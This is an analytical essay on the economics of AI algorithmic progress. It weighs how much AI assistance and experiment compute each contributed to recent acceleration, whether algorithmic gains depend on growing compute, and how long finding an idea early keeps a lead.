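His main assumption is that Anthropic scaled up experiment compute in proportion to AI's help, and there is a good economic reason to expect this. In the formula, when labour and compute both grow K-fold, one more unit of compute adds the same amount of progress as before. If the price of compute and the value of progress haven't changed, the company should keep buying compute until it has grown as much as labour.

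But the cost of each extra unit of compute may rise as a company uses more. Extra chips are scarce, and diverting them from training runs or paying customers costs more as the company diverts more. If the cost of an additional unit rose 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute, a company that weighs costs against benefits would expand compute much less. AI would then account for about 80 per cent of the joint gain, or 64 per cent of the whole acceleration. Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, but testing his assumption would require figures from before and after the acceleration.

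Part of the disagreement is about what it means to credit AI. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, METR could reasonably credit AI with the combined gain from its help and the compute. Tadepalli's split is more useful for deciding whether to restrict experiment compute, and he thinks his result supports restricting it. With K = 4, a company that couldn't add experiment compute would still get a 2.1-fold speed-up from AI.

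### A one-time speed-up from reasoning training

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that AI's help with research may not be the main cause of the acceleration. Instead, learning to train reasoning models may have given each company a one-time speed-up, at different times. If Anthropic got much of the benefit later than OpenAI, comparing Anthropic's recent progress with its own past would show a large acceleration. Data from all developers would show a smaller one, because some of them had already sped up. That fits METR's drop from 1.9 to 1.4.

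Public data offer some support. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2024. It also mentions a 40 per cent acceleration in October 2024 on METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. OpenAI's AECI scores also jumped early, from 127 for GPT-4o to 142.5 for o1, with almost no change in pre-training loss.

The timing fits Anthropic less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, eight months before the point from which METR measures the acceleration, so the benefit would have had to build up slowly.

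Reinforcement learning doesn't affect pre-training loss, so it can't directly explain why loss fell much faster in 2026 than before at both companies. Pre-training must have improved too, through better methods, better data or more compute. Reasoning models could have contributed indirectly by writing better training text, which would make the effect of reasoning training hard to distinguish from AI speeding up research.

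## Whether algorithmic gains depend on growing compute

Final training runs use only a small part of developers' compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for experiments. The modest size of the training runs behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore does not by itself show that algorithms would keep improving if developers stopped adding compute.

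Growing compute can help algorithmic progress by letting researchers test more ideas and by allowing training runs large enough to benefit from innovations that help little at small scale. A legal limit on the size of training runs would not affect most experiments, while a shortage of chips would restrict both experiments and large training runs.

### Experiment compute as an input to research

In the model behind Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, experiments produce all algorithmic progress. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute:

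Y = F(A × C)

Here C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. A second equation, from a standard economic model of research, describes how A improves:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experiment compute. The exponent λ describes how much running more experiments speeds up research, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If experiment compute grows steadily, this ratio settles at a constant value, which means that A^β must grow as fast as E^λ. In the long run, therefore:

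growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If training compute and experiment compute both grow at a rate g, time horizon grows at:

growth rate of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here s is the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. If s is constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues combined this with OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, whereas they would reach it in 2029 if past trends continued.

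The same model estimates past algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.9 to 37. If the model is right, that pace depends on growing compute and would fall to about 1.9-fold a year if the growth of compute halved. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but more slowly each year. If β is 1, for example, efficiency would grow 2.3-fold in the first year after compute stopped growing, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.4-fold in the third. The total gain over those three years would be about 5-fold, compared with more than 40-fold if compute had kept growing.

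These results depend on strong assumptions. The model treats experiment compute as the only research input, so extra researchers, human or AI, can't make up for a shortage of it. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep speeding up AI research without more hardware. The model also assumes that training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, and that s stays constant at scales nobody has reached.

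To test the last assumption, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single value of s explains about 91 per cent of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, or 95 per cent after correcting for how each model divides its compute between size and data. The gains level off somewhat for the largest models. If that pattern is real, slower compute growth would delay reaching a time horizon of one week by seven years instead of two.

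But this test covers only the effect of training compute, so it provides no evidence that experiment compute drives algorithmic progress. The historical record doesn't provide any either. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which is just as consistent with algorithms improving independently of compute.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers as an input. With this change, halving compute growth while the number of researchers keeps growing as before reduces the growth of time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. They give labour an exponent of 0.67, citing *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). That essay gives 0.67 as the exponent for compute, so the two exponents seem to have been swapped. Correcting this would make compute matter more.

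The harder case is when AI systems do the research, because labour could then grow extremely fast. Ho and Whitfill estimate the returns to research, r, from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. An r of 1 means that doubling all research inputs doubles algorithmic efficiency, and an r of 2 means that it quadruples efficiency. Experiment compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and efficiency 3-fold, which gives an r of about 0.95. Other methods give central estimates above 1, the level at which automated research could keep accelerating.

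If only labour grows, though, the returns shrink to about a third, which is labour's exponent. The estimate of 0.95 becomes 0.32, so doubling the number of researchers would eventually raise efficiency by only about 25 per cent. After this adjustment, all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates fall below 1. The result depends on their guess that compute's exponent equals its share of research spending. Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli used to analyse Anthropic's acceleration, gives compute a lower exponent, 0.45, which would reduce the returns by a little under half.

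### How much compute past innovations needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper.

"Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the compute for Grok 4's training run. Its experiments ran on one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single Nvidia H100. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, often because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, which can be checked without training a whole model. Such innovations can still need a lot of hardware. The ZeRO paper, which introduced a way to spread training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50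 H100s.

Among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount needed grew 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4). Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more. If the trend continues, a typical innovation of this kind will need 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

Barnett also asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a strict compute limit. About half needed no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more than eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

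His figures leave out failed experiments, much of the later work to confirm that an idea helps large models, unpublished innovations, and all of post-training. But researchers with less compute would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. The bigger problem is that the count gives every innovation equal weight, so half of the innovations could account for far more or far less than half of the progress.

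Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, is more pessimistic about what research can achieve with little compute. He worked on Sanderson and colleagues' study of compute-dependent innovations, and argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few experiments are near frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to show the value of innovations that look useless on a smaller cluster.

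The transformer counts against Josephson's argument, because it was the largest advance in his survey and its inventors needed little compute. His point about validation is stronger. Epoch AI's newsletter quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Some useful ideas can't be validated in a small model at all. Training GPT-2 to reason, for example, would probably have been a waste of time.

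### When better algorithms need larger training runs

The transformer was cheap to invent, but it became far more valuable as developers trained larger models. The usual formula for AI capability leaves this out:

capability = A × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Doubling A always doubles capability, however small the training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts this with an extreme case of scale dependence:

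capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) means whichever of A and T is smaller. If A is already as large as T, improving the algorithms further adds nothing until compute grows. Suppose both start at 100, in arbitrary units:

| Situation | A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Better algorithms, same compute | 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
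| Same algorithms, more compute | 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Better algorithms, more compute | 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Suppose researchers double A in the first year, and developers double compute in the second. Capability doubles each year under the usual formula, but under the second formula it stays the same in the first year and quadruples in the second. With the second formula, if compute had stayed at 100, capability would have stayed at 10,000 however good the algorithms became.

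The usual formula, which divides capability by compute, is misleading in the second case. It gives 100 after the first year and 200 after the second, so algorithms appear to have doubled in quality in the second year, although nobody invented anything that year.

Real innovations are less extreme, since even small transformers beat LSTMs in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Forethought uses the first version of their results to estimate how fast algorithms would have improved without larger training runs. With compute growing as it did between 2017 and 2025, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from switching from LSTMs to transformers.

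These figures are rough, because Gundlach and colleagues later cut their estimate of the total gain sharply, and the result would change at another fixed level of compute. They also cover only pre-training. Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, because a model has to succeed at some tasks before a developer can reward it, but Forethought found no study that measures how the gain changes with compute.

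### Whether researchers would find other kinds of ideas

Past gains may depend on scale because researchers were looking for algorithms that suited growing training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that if compute had been scarce, they would have had little reason to look for such algorithms and no way to test them. If compute stayed scarce, they might instead find better ways to use small training runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of shift in research directed technical change.

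This is a good reason not to treat the 13-month doubling time as a forecast. The figure measures how well ideas from a period of rapid compute growth work at a small scale, though nobody chose those ideas to work at that scale. But there is little direct evidence on how much better researchers would do if they had to work at a fixed scale.

The NanoGPT speedrun comes closest to showing rapid algorithmic gains without growing compute, since contestants work only on a small model, though many of their ideas probably came from elsewhere. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a METR experiment in which AI agents attempted the same task. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors could still find improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed.

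DeepSeek is a less clear example. It trained DeepSeek-V3 cheaply under export controls, but this may not show that scarcity produces better ideas. Josephson points out that the methods that helped most, such as mixture-of-experts, work best at large scales. DeepSeek also had far more chips than the laboratories where most small-scale research takes place, though fewer than its rivals.

Forethought adds that scale dependence makes the past a less reliable guide. Each increase in compute may make new ideas useful, and researchers need time to explore them. If compute froze soon after a large increase, many of these ideas might still be unexplored, so progress could be faster than past progress at fixed compute suggests. It could also be slower if the newly useful ideas were few or weak.

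For the same reason, it may be hard to slow algorithmic progress while compute keeps growing. At a large enough scale, even a badly tuned transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, so researchers would need less skill to notice the transformer's advantage. Limiting the size of training runs would slow AI progress more than estimates of a steady threefold algorithmic gain each year imply, because part of that gain depends on larger runs.

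### Davidson's correction for growing compute

Davidson examines how much scale dependence should change forecasts of a software intelligence explosion. Many of these forecasts estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If larger training runs inflate measured efficiency gains, they also inflate these estimates of r.

He illustrates the problem with invented figures for mixture-of-experts, in which the method gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10²⁵. If the gain rises smoothly in between, it is about 1.8-fold at 10²² FLOP. A company that adopted the method at 10²² FLOP but first measured the gain at 10²⁵ would record a 4-fold gain, even though more than half of it, in orders of magnitude, came from the extra compute.

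In his main example, a company's training compute triples between 2025 and 2026, and the usual comparison gives an algorithmic gain of 3.3-fold. Training with the 2026 algorithms but only 2025's compute removes the effect of that growth and gives 2.5-fold.

On a log scale, the correction removes about a quarter of the measured progress. This changes the prediction only if r was slightly above 1 before the correction. If the company's research inputs tripled during the year, the correction would lower r from 1.1 (ln 3.3/ln 3) to 0.83, and the prediction would change from an explosion to a slowdown. If the measured gain had been 10-fold, the correction would lower r from 2.1 to 1.6, and the prediction would still be an explosion.

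Davidson thinks the true bias is small, because he guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. If they do, compute has little time to grow between when an idea is discovered and when its effect is measured. They also regularly update the algorithm they use as a baseline, so the growing advantage of older ideas no longer counts as new progress.

In his example, suppose the year's improvements arrive in four equal batches, one each quarter, and all depend on scale to the same degree. Compute grows about 1.3-fold in a quarter, which inflates each batch's measured gain by about 2 per cent. Over four quarters this compounds to about 7 per cent, compared with 33 per cent when the gain is measured once over the whole year.

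This argument is convincing about measurement if companies do measure progress this way, which outsiders can't confirm. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if compute stopped growing. The researchers in the example used 2026's experiment compute to find their 2026 algorithms, and retraining with those algorithms on a smaller budget doesn't remove that advantage. The corrected figure also covers only one year. After several years at fixed compute, researchers might have used up most of the ideas that work well at that scale.

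### How strong the compute bottleneck is

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho is more pessimistic about progress at fixed compute. In existing models of an intelligence explosion, algorithmic progress comes from research effort, or from a mixture of effort and experiments. If much of that progress came from training old ideas at larger scales, those models overestimate what automated researchers could achieve without more compute. Ho accepts that automated researchers might make up for the lack of compute by finding ideas with large gains at existing scales, or many ideas with smaller gains. But he suspects this is hard, since human researchers would otherwise have found such ideas already.

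He guesses that algorithmic progress is 10-fold a year, well above the 3-fold rate in many earlier forecasts, and the faster rate makes an explosion more likely. On balance, he still considers one less likely than he did before studying the question. He gives about a 15 per cent chance to something as extreme as 100,000-fold software progress in a year.

Part of the disagreement with Davidson comes from looking at different kinds of measurement. Ho's main evidence compares modern transformers with LSTMs over more than a decade, and scale dependence can inflate results most over such a long period. Davidson is describing comparisons within one company over a few months. Old public estimates could therefore be badly inflated while companies' internal figures are nearly right.

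Even Ho thinks better data is a stronger explanation for recent progress than scale-dependent innovations, which supports Davidson's view of the role of training runs. Better data may improve models without larger runs, so Ho thinks improved reinforcement learning environments could possibly drive an intelligence explosion on their own.

None of this shows that developers could keep up rapid progress without more compute for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Other research uses a lot of compute too, so the recent acceleration didn't happen at fixed compute.

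*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that for progress to keep accelerating with training compute held fixed, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to increase research effort by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which implies a gain of 9 per cent per point since early 2025. That is probably an overestimate, though the gain per point may be rising as models improve. The 15 per cent estimate uses the simple A × T formula, so the required increase is higher if better algorithms need larger training runs to produce gains.

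Experiments could narrow the range of answers. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a cheaper option, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

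## Whether finding an idea earlier gives a lasting lead

If researchers find a useful algorithmic idea six months earlier than they otherwise would have, their models are better for a while. We can't tell how much better, or for how long, from measured rates of progress or from Shapley shares, which ignore timing. The size and length of the lead depend on what finding the idea early changes afterwards. Four simple cases cover the main possibilities.

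All four assume that training compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, which are round numbers within the range of published estimates. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year. To express a lead as time, we can ask how long ordinary growth would take to produce the same gain:

lead in years = ln(gain in effective compute) / ln 12

This compares AI with what it would have been on the same date without the head start. The same arithmetic works for one company and its rivals, except that the company's lead ends when the rivals copy the idea.

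### One idea comes early and nothing else changes

An idea that halves the compute needed for a given capability doubles effective compute. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the idea gives a lead of ln 2 / ln 12 years, or about 3.3 months. The lead would be six months if only training compute were growing, but algorithms are improving too.

Finding an idea six months early gives a lead that lasts six months. By then researchers would have found the idea anyway, so the algorithms and compute are the same as they would have been without the head start. A capability that would otherwise have arrived in month 5 arrives between months 1 and 2, but one that would have arrived in year 3 still arrives in year 3.

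An idea's value determines the size of the lead, and the length of the head start determines how long it lasts. In a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Amodei describes gains of about 1.2-fold as frequent, 2-fold as occasional and 10-fold as rare. At the assumed rates, these gains equal 0.9, 3.3 and 11 months of ordinary growth. But even a 10-fold idea can't bring any capability forward by more than six months, because everyone would have had the idea by then.

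### All later ideas come early too

If the early idea also brings every later idea forward by six months, algorithms stay six months ahead of where they would have been, which makes them 3^0.5, or 1.73, times as efficient. This lead is permanent, but it amounts to only 2.7 months of overall progress because the chips don't arrive any sooner.

In general, if algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of a each year and compute by a factor of c:

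lead = head start × ln a / (ln a + ln c)

The fraction is algorithms' share of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. The table holds compute growth at 4-fold a year and varies the pace of algorithmic progress. The slowest pace is Gundlach's estimate from the NanoGPT speedrun, and the fastest is Ho's best guess for all of training.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Algorithms' share of growth | Lasting gain in effective compute | Lead from a six-month head start |
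|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 25% | 1.26-fold | 1.5 months |
| 3-fold | 44% | 1.73-fold | 2.7 months |
| 10-fold | 62% | 3.16-fold | 3.7 months |

If compute stopped growing, algorithms would be the only source of progress and the lead would be the full six months.

A single idea that gives a 2-fold improvement produces a lead of 3.3 months while it lasts, compared with 2.7 months from moving the whole sequence of discoveries forward, because the idea is worth more than six months of average algorithmic progress. Over several years, moving the whole sequence forward matters far more. But this requires researchers to make each later discovery earlier too, and an early success may only bring them to harder problems sooner.

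### Ideas get harder to find

The research equation in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast captures this difficulty. With research effort written as R and 1 − β written as p, it becomes:

dA/dt = R × Aᵖ

A is algorithmic efficiency, and p describes how past progress affects the next step. If p is 1, a given effort raises efficiency by the same percentage whatever its current level. If p is 0, a given effort adds the same absolute amount, so going from 10 to 11 takes as much effort as going from 1 to 2. Whenever p is below 1, each further 1% gain takes more effort than the last.

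To find out what happens to a head start, divide both sides by Aᵖ. The left side becomes A^(−p) × dA/dt, which is the rate of change of A^(1−p)/(1 − p). Adding up both sides over time gives:

A(t)^(1−p) = A(0)^(1−p) + (1 − p) × (total research effort since the start)

A head start changes only the first term on the right. If an early idea raises A from 1 to 2 at the start and research effort stays the same, it adds the same 2^(1−p) − 1 to A^(1−p) at every later date. Because A^(1−p) keeps growing, the lead shrinks in relative terms.

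With p = 0, the extra amount is simply 1. When efficiency would otherwise have reached 10, it is 11, so the doubling has become a 10 per cent lead. Higher values of p make the lead fade more slowly:

| p | Lead at the start | Lead when the baseline reaches 10 | Lead when the baseline reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 28% | 8% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the baseline triples each year, it takes about two years and one month to reach 10. If p is 0, the lead falls from 3.3 months to about two weeks over that time.

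The lead never quite disappears, because ideas are interchangeable in the equation. Researchers who already have the early idea spend their time looking for other ideas, and whatever they find adds to the total. This benefit is absent if only one idea is found earlier and all the others are found when they would have been anyway.

The equation also shows how much the permanent lead of 2.7 months depends on research effort. If all algorithms are six months ahead today but research effort isn't, and p is 0, the 1.73-fold advantage shrinks after two years to 8 per cent, a lead of about 11 days.

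### What estimates of research returns imply

How fast a lead fades depends on p, which researchers can estimate from the history of a field. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to do this. The return to research, r, equals λ/β, where λ measures how much adding research inputs speeds up discovery. Since p is 1 − β, it follows that:

p = 1 − λ/r

So r alone doesn't determine how fast a lead fades. For example, r is 1 if λ is 1 and p is 0, but also if λ is 0.4 and p is 0.6.

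*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. This gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which put p at about 0. In the rough calibration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, algorithms and research inputs both triple each year, so r is about 1. If research effort enters the equation in direct proportion, p is again about 0.

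Chess software gives a higher value. Erdil and colleagues estimate an r of 0.825 for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on the same work for a λ of about 0.4. Together these give a p of about 0.5. The Stockfish data were by far the best available for this kind of estimate, but chess programs are very different from language models.

The λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes discovery 2.6 times as fast, but Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many studies, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs. If λ were 0.4 for AI too, with the ratio λ/β unchanged, p would be about 0.7. A doubling would then leave a lead of 45 per cent, rather than 10 per cent, when the baseline reached 10.

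The data can't settle this. Erdil and colleagues report that researchers often can't rule out a λ of 0, which would mean that research input makes no difference. Chan and colleagues say that growing compute may have inflated the estimates of r. For any given λ, a lower r means a lower p, so correcting for this would imply that leads fade faster. All of these estimates put p below 1, which implies that a lead fades if research effort doesn't change, but the implied speed varies.

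### Ideas that have to wait for compute

An idea that helps only large models gives little advantage to someone who finds it while models are small. With Davidson's invented figures for mixture-of-experts, the method gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, so finding it six months early gives a lead of two weeks. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is 4-fold, which equals almost seven months of ordinary growth.

At 4-fold growth a year, training runs take more than eight years to grow from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOP. If an idea becomes valuable only at the larger scale, a six-month head start at the beginning of that period is over long before then. In the extreme case, where capability is min(A, T) × T and algorithms are already ahead of compute, an early discovery changes nothing until compute catches up.

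The Chinchilla correction fits this pattern well. The better rule would have given almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP but a gain of about 3.6-fold for Gopher, or roughly six months of growth at the assumed rates. If DeepMind had known the rule before training Gopher, it could have trained a much better model with the same compute.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives two reasons why the correction came only in 2022. The mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and finding it took experiments that needed a lot of compute. If so, the date of the discovery depended on compute, so we can't change the date and hold everything else fixed. But Porian and colleagues later traced the mistake largely to how the original experiments treated small models, so a careful researcher might have caught it earlier with less compute.

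Developers also need time to use a discovery. The Chinchilla paper found that training makes the best use of compute at about 20 tokens per parameter. Google announced PaLM within days of that paper, but had already trained it on fewer than two tokens per parameter, so the finding could only help with later models.

Mixture-of-experts took much longer to come into wide use. Researchers proposed the basic idea in 1991, and a Google team applied it to large language models in 2017, but most of the best-known language models of the next few years were still dense. DeepSeek-V3, a prominent mixture-of-experts model, came out in December 2024. If researchers had proposed the original idea six months earlier, it would almost certainly have made no difference to DeepSeek-V3.

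Getting an efficient large-scale mixture-of-experts model working six months earlier could have made a difference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumes a 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests perhaps 3-fold with DeepSeek's refinements. At the assumed rates, these gains equal 3.3 and 5.3 months of progress. Much of the benefit came from work that followed the original proposal, which shows why it is hard to date an idea.

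Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, had to wait for better models. Christiano (2023), who worked on it at OpenAI, recounts the history in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He tried it on LSTM language models in mid-2017, but the results didn't look promising enough to scale up. A team at OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and ChatGPT made the method famous in late 2022. Christiano had also expected more ambitious follow-up methods to work on fairly small models, and later judged that he had underestimated the necessary scale by a factor of about 100.

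The history of chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering) is more disputed. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture says that for years only a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew the technique. Conjecture argues that this delay slowed progress drastically, because developers started training models to reason this way only once the technique became public. Christiano replies that it became popular at about the time models became good enough to use it, so the delay had almost no effect. His explanation fits the other examples better, but neither side measured how well earlier models could have used the technique.

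### Gains that become obsolete

Vladimir Nesov doubts that every algorithmic gain stays useful forever. He compares algorithmic progress to a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next, and ten times as many pears the year after. The farm doesn't end up with a thousand times as much fruit. He argues that many algorithmic gains apply only to the models and tasks that matter at the time, so multiplying them over many years overstates the total.

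One of Nesov's examples is filtering training data, which stops helping once a model needs more text than the filter leaves. Similarly, if models come to learn most of their important abilities through reinforcement learning, improvements that only lower pre-training loss may stop mattering. Nesov also cites a comparison in which six years of improvements to the transformer add up to a 5-fold gain on the same data. That is about 1.3-fold a year, far below the usual estimates of 3- or 4-fold, although the comparison leaves out mixture-of-experts.

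Obsolescence makes a lead shrink faster. In the example with p = 0, suppose half of the extra efficiency from the early idea becomes obsolete each year while the baseline keeps growing 3-fold. By the time the baseline reaches 10, the lead is about 2 per cent instead of 10 per cent. An idea that becomes obsolete within its six-month head start loses its advantage before others would have found it.

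A commenter objected that most well-known improvements, including the transformer, the Chinchilla rule and reinforcement learning for reasoning, are still useful at larger scales. The objection is strong for the largest innovations, whose value has grown with compute. Nesov's argument applies better to data filters and methods tuned to particular benchmarks. If better data accounts for much of recent progress, more of that progress may be short-lived than the history of model design suggests.

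### Speeding up now and slowing down later

Christiano argues that faster progress now can lead to slower progress later. He was answering critics who thought his work on RLHF had brought dangerous AI closer by making models more useful and profitable. If developers had avoided the method, he writes, it would have taken people longer to recognise what AI could do. Progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they did.

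The gap between what existing models could do and what developers have got out of them is often called an overhang. Finding an idea early uses up some of the overhang and leaves less for later. In a reply to Conjecture, Christiano suggests, as an illustration, that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring later milestones forward by only half a year. Investment, chip production, training researchers and building products all take time, and they speed up by less than a year.

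The figure of one half is a guess, but the reasoning resembles the case in which all later ideas come early. In that case, a one-year head start in algorithms brings capabilities forward by only 0.44 years, because compute doesn't arrive any earlier. The timing matters to Christiano because he thinks safety research becomes much more useful as dangerous systems get closer. If a year of research later is worth twice as much as a year now, losing one year now and regaining half a year later cancel out.

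Conjecture replies that AI progress looks exponential in its early stages, so even a small early push can have large consequences later. The absolute gap in capability does keep growing on an exponential curve, but commenters pointed out that a one-time doubling of capability only brings every later level forward by one doubling time, so the lead in time stays constant. They also objected that the "small" push in the post's graph was equal to a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe.

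Weak evidence suggests that fast progress isn't followed by a slowdown. A researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology, reported in the same discussion that large advances in AI and other fields didn't seem to change the later rate of progress. The work was preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics. It also mostly covered technologies that were still improving exponentially, so it couldn't show what happens when a field starts to run out of ideas.

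### Ideas that lead to other ideas

The most direct reason to expect a lasting lead is that some ideas make others possible. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives the example of residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a network. They are now common in language models, including transformers, and Ho and Whitfill note that work in computer vision heavily inspired this use. Finding such an idea early may bring forward a series of later discoveries.

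But most discoveries need more than one earlier idea. The transformer also relied on attention, which researchers had developed for translation. If one of two necessary ideas comes six months early and the other arrives on schedule, the discovery that combines them may not come sooner. The early idea has a lasting effect only if the lack of it was delaying the discovery. Methods that depend on scale may be delayed by a lack of compute instead.

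### Efficiency that attracts investment

Finding an idea early can also help a company get compute sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a loop in which better AI brings in more money, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. This loop can operate within one company as well as across the economy, and AI companies can raise money on investors' expectations before the revenue arrives.

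If all later ideas come six months early and the extra investment brings compute forward by three months, the lead rises from 2.7 to 4.3 months. If compute also comes six months early, the lead is the full six months. Investment that brings compute forward is the clearest way for a head start in algorithms to grow and last, but chips and data centres take time to build, so money may not bring them forward by much.

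The debate over RLHF shows how uncertain the size of this effect is. One critic of Christiano says ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra AI investment and a race between Microsoft and Google, and attributes most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. The critic guesses that ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, while Christiano guesses one to four weeks. He thinks people would soon have discovered anyway how good language models had become, and that training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well as RLHF.

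### Efficiency that speeds up research

Better AI can also help researchers find the next idea, so research effort would not stay the same after a head start. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a lead keeps its relative size if a 1 per cent rise in efficiency makes new improvements arrive 1 per cent faster, including the effect of AI's help with research. The lead shrinks if they speed up by less than 1 per cent and grows if they speed up by more.

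The paper's rough figures of 9 and 15 per cent per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index imply an AI contribution of about 0.6 per cent, which is probably too high. If p would be 0 without AI's help, AI raises it to about 0.6. A doubling would then leave a 34 per cent lead when the baseline reached 10, compared with 10 per cent if AI contributed nothing.

The result changes more sharply if AI systems do all the research. Chan and colleagues model this by making research labour proportional to A, which turns the equation into:

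dA/dt = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

Progress now depends only on how good the algorithms already are, so starting with better algorithms is like starting further along the same path, and the lead in time never changes. With Chan and colleagues' averages for λ and β, and their assumption that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an early doubling means that every later level is reached 4.5 months sooner.

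Progress keeps accelerating in this calculation, so a constant lead in time becomes a growing lead in efficiency. A 2-fold advantage at the start grows to about 9-fold by the time the baseline reaches 10. If λ were smaller than β, the lead in time would still be constant, but the efficiency advantage would shrink.

This calculation ignores limits on compute and data, and it uses the doubtful λ of 1.40. If experiments need compute that AI researchers can't replace, research effort won't rise in proportion to A, and the lead could fade even with full automation. A six-month head start is therefore most likely to last if it comes shortly before AI takes over most of the research and researchers can keep finding ideas without waiting for more chips.
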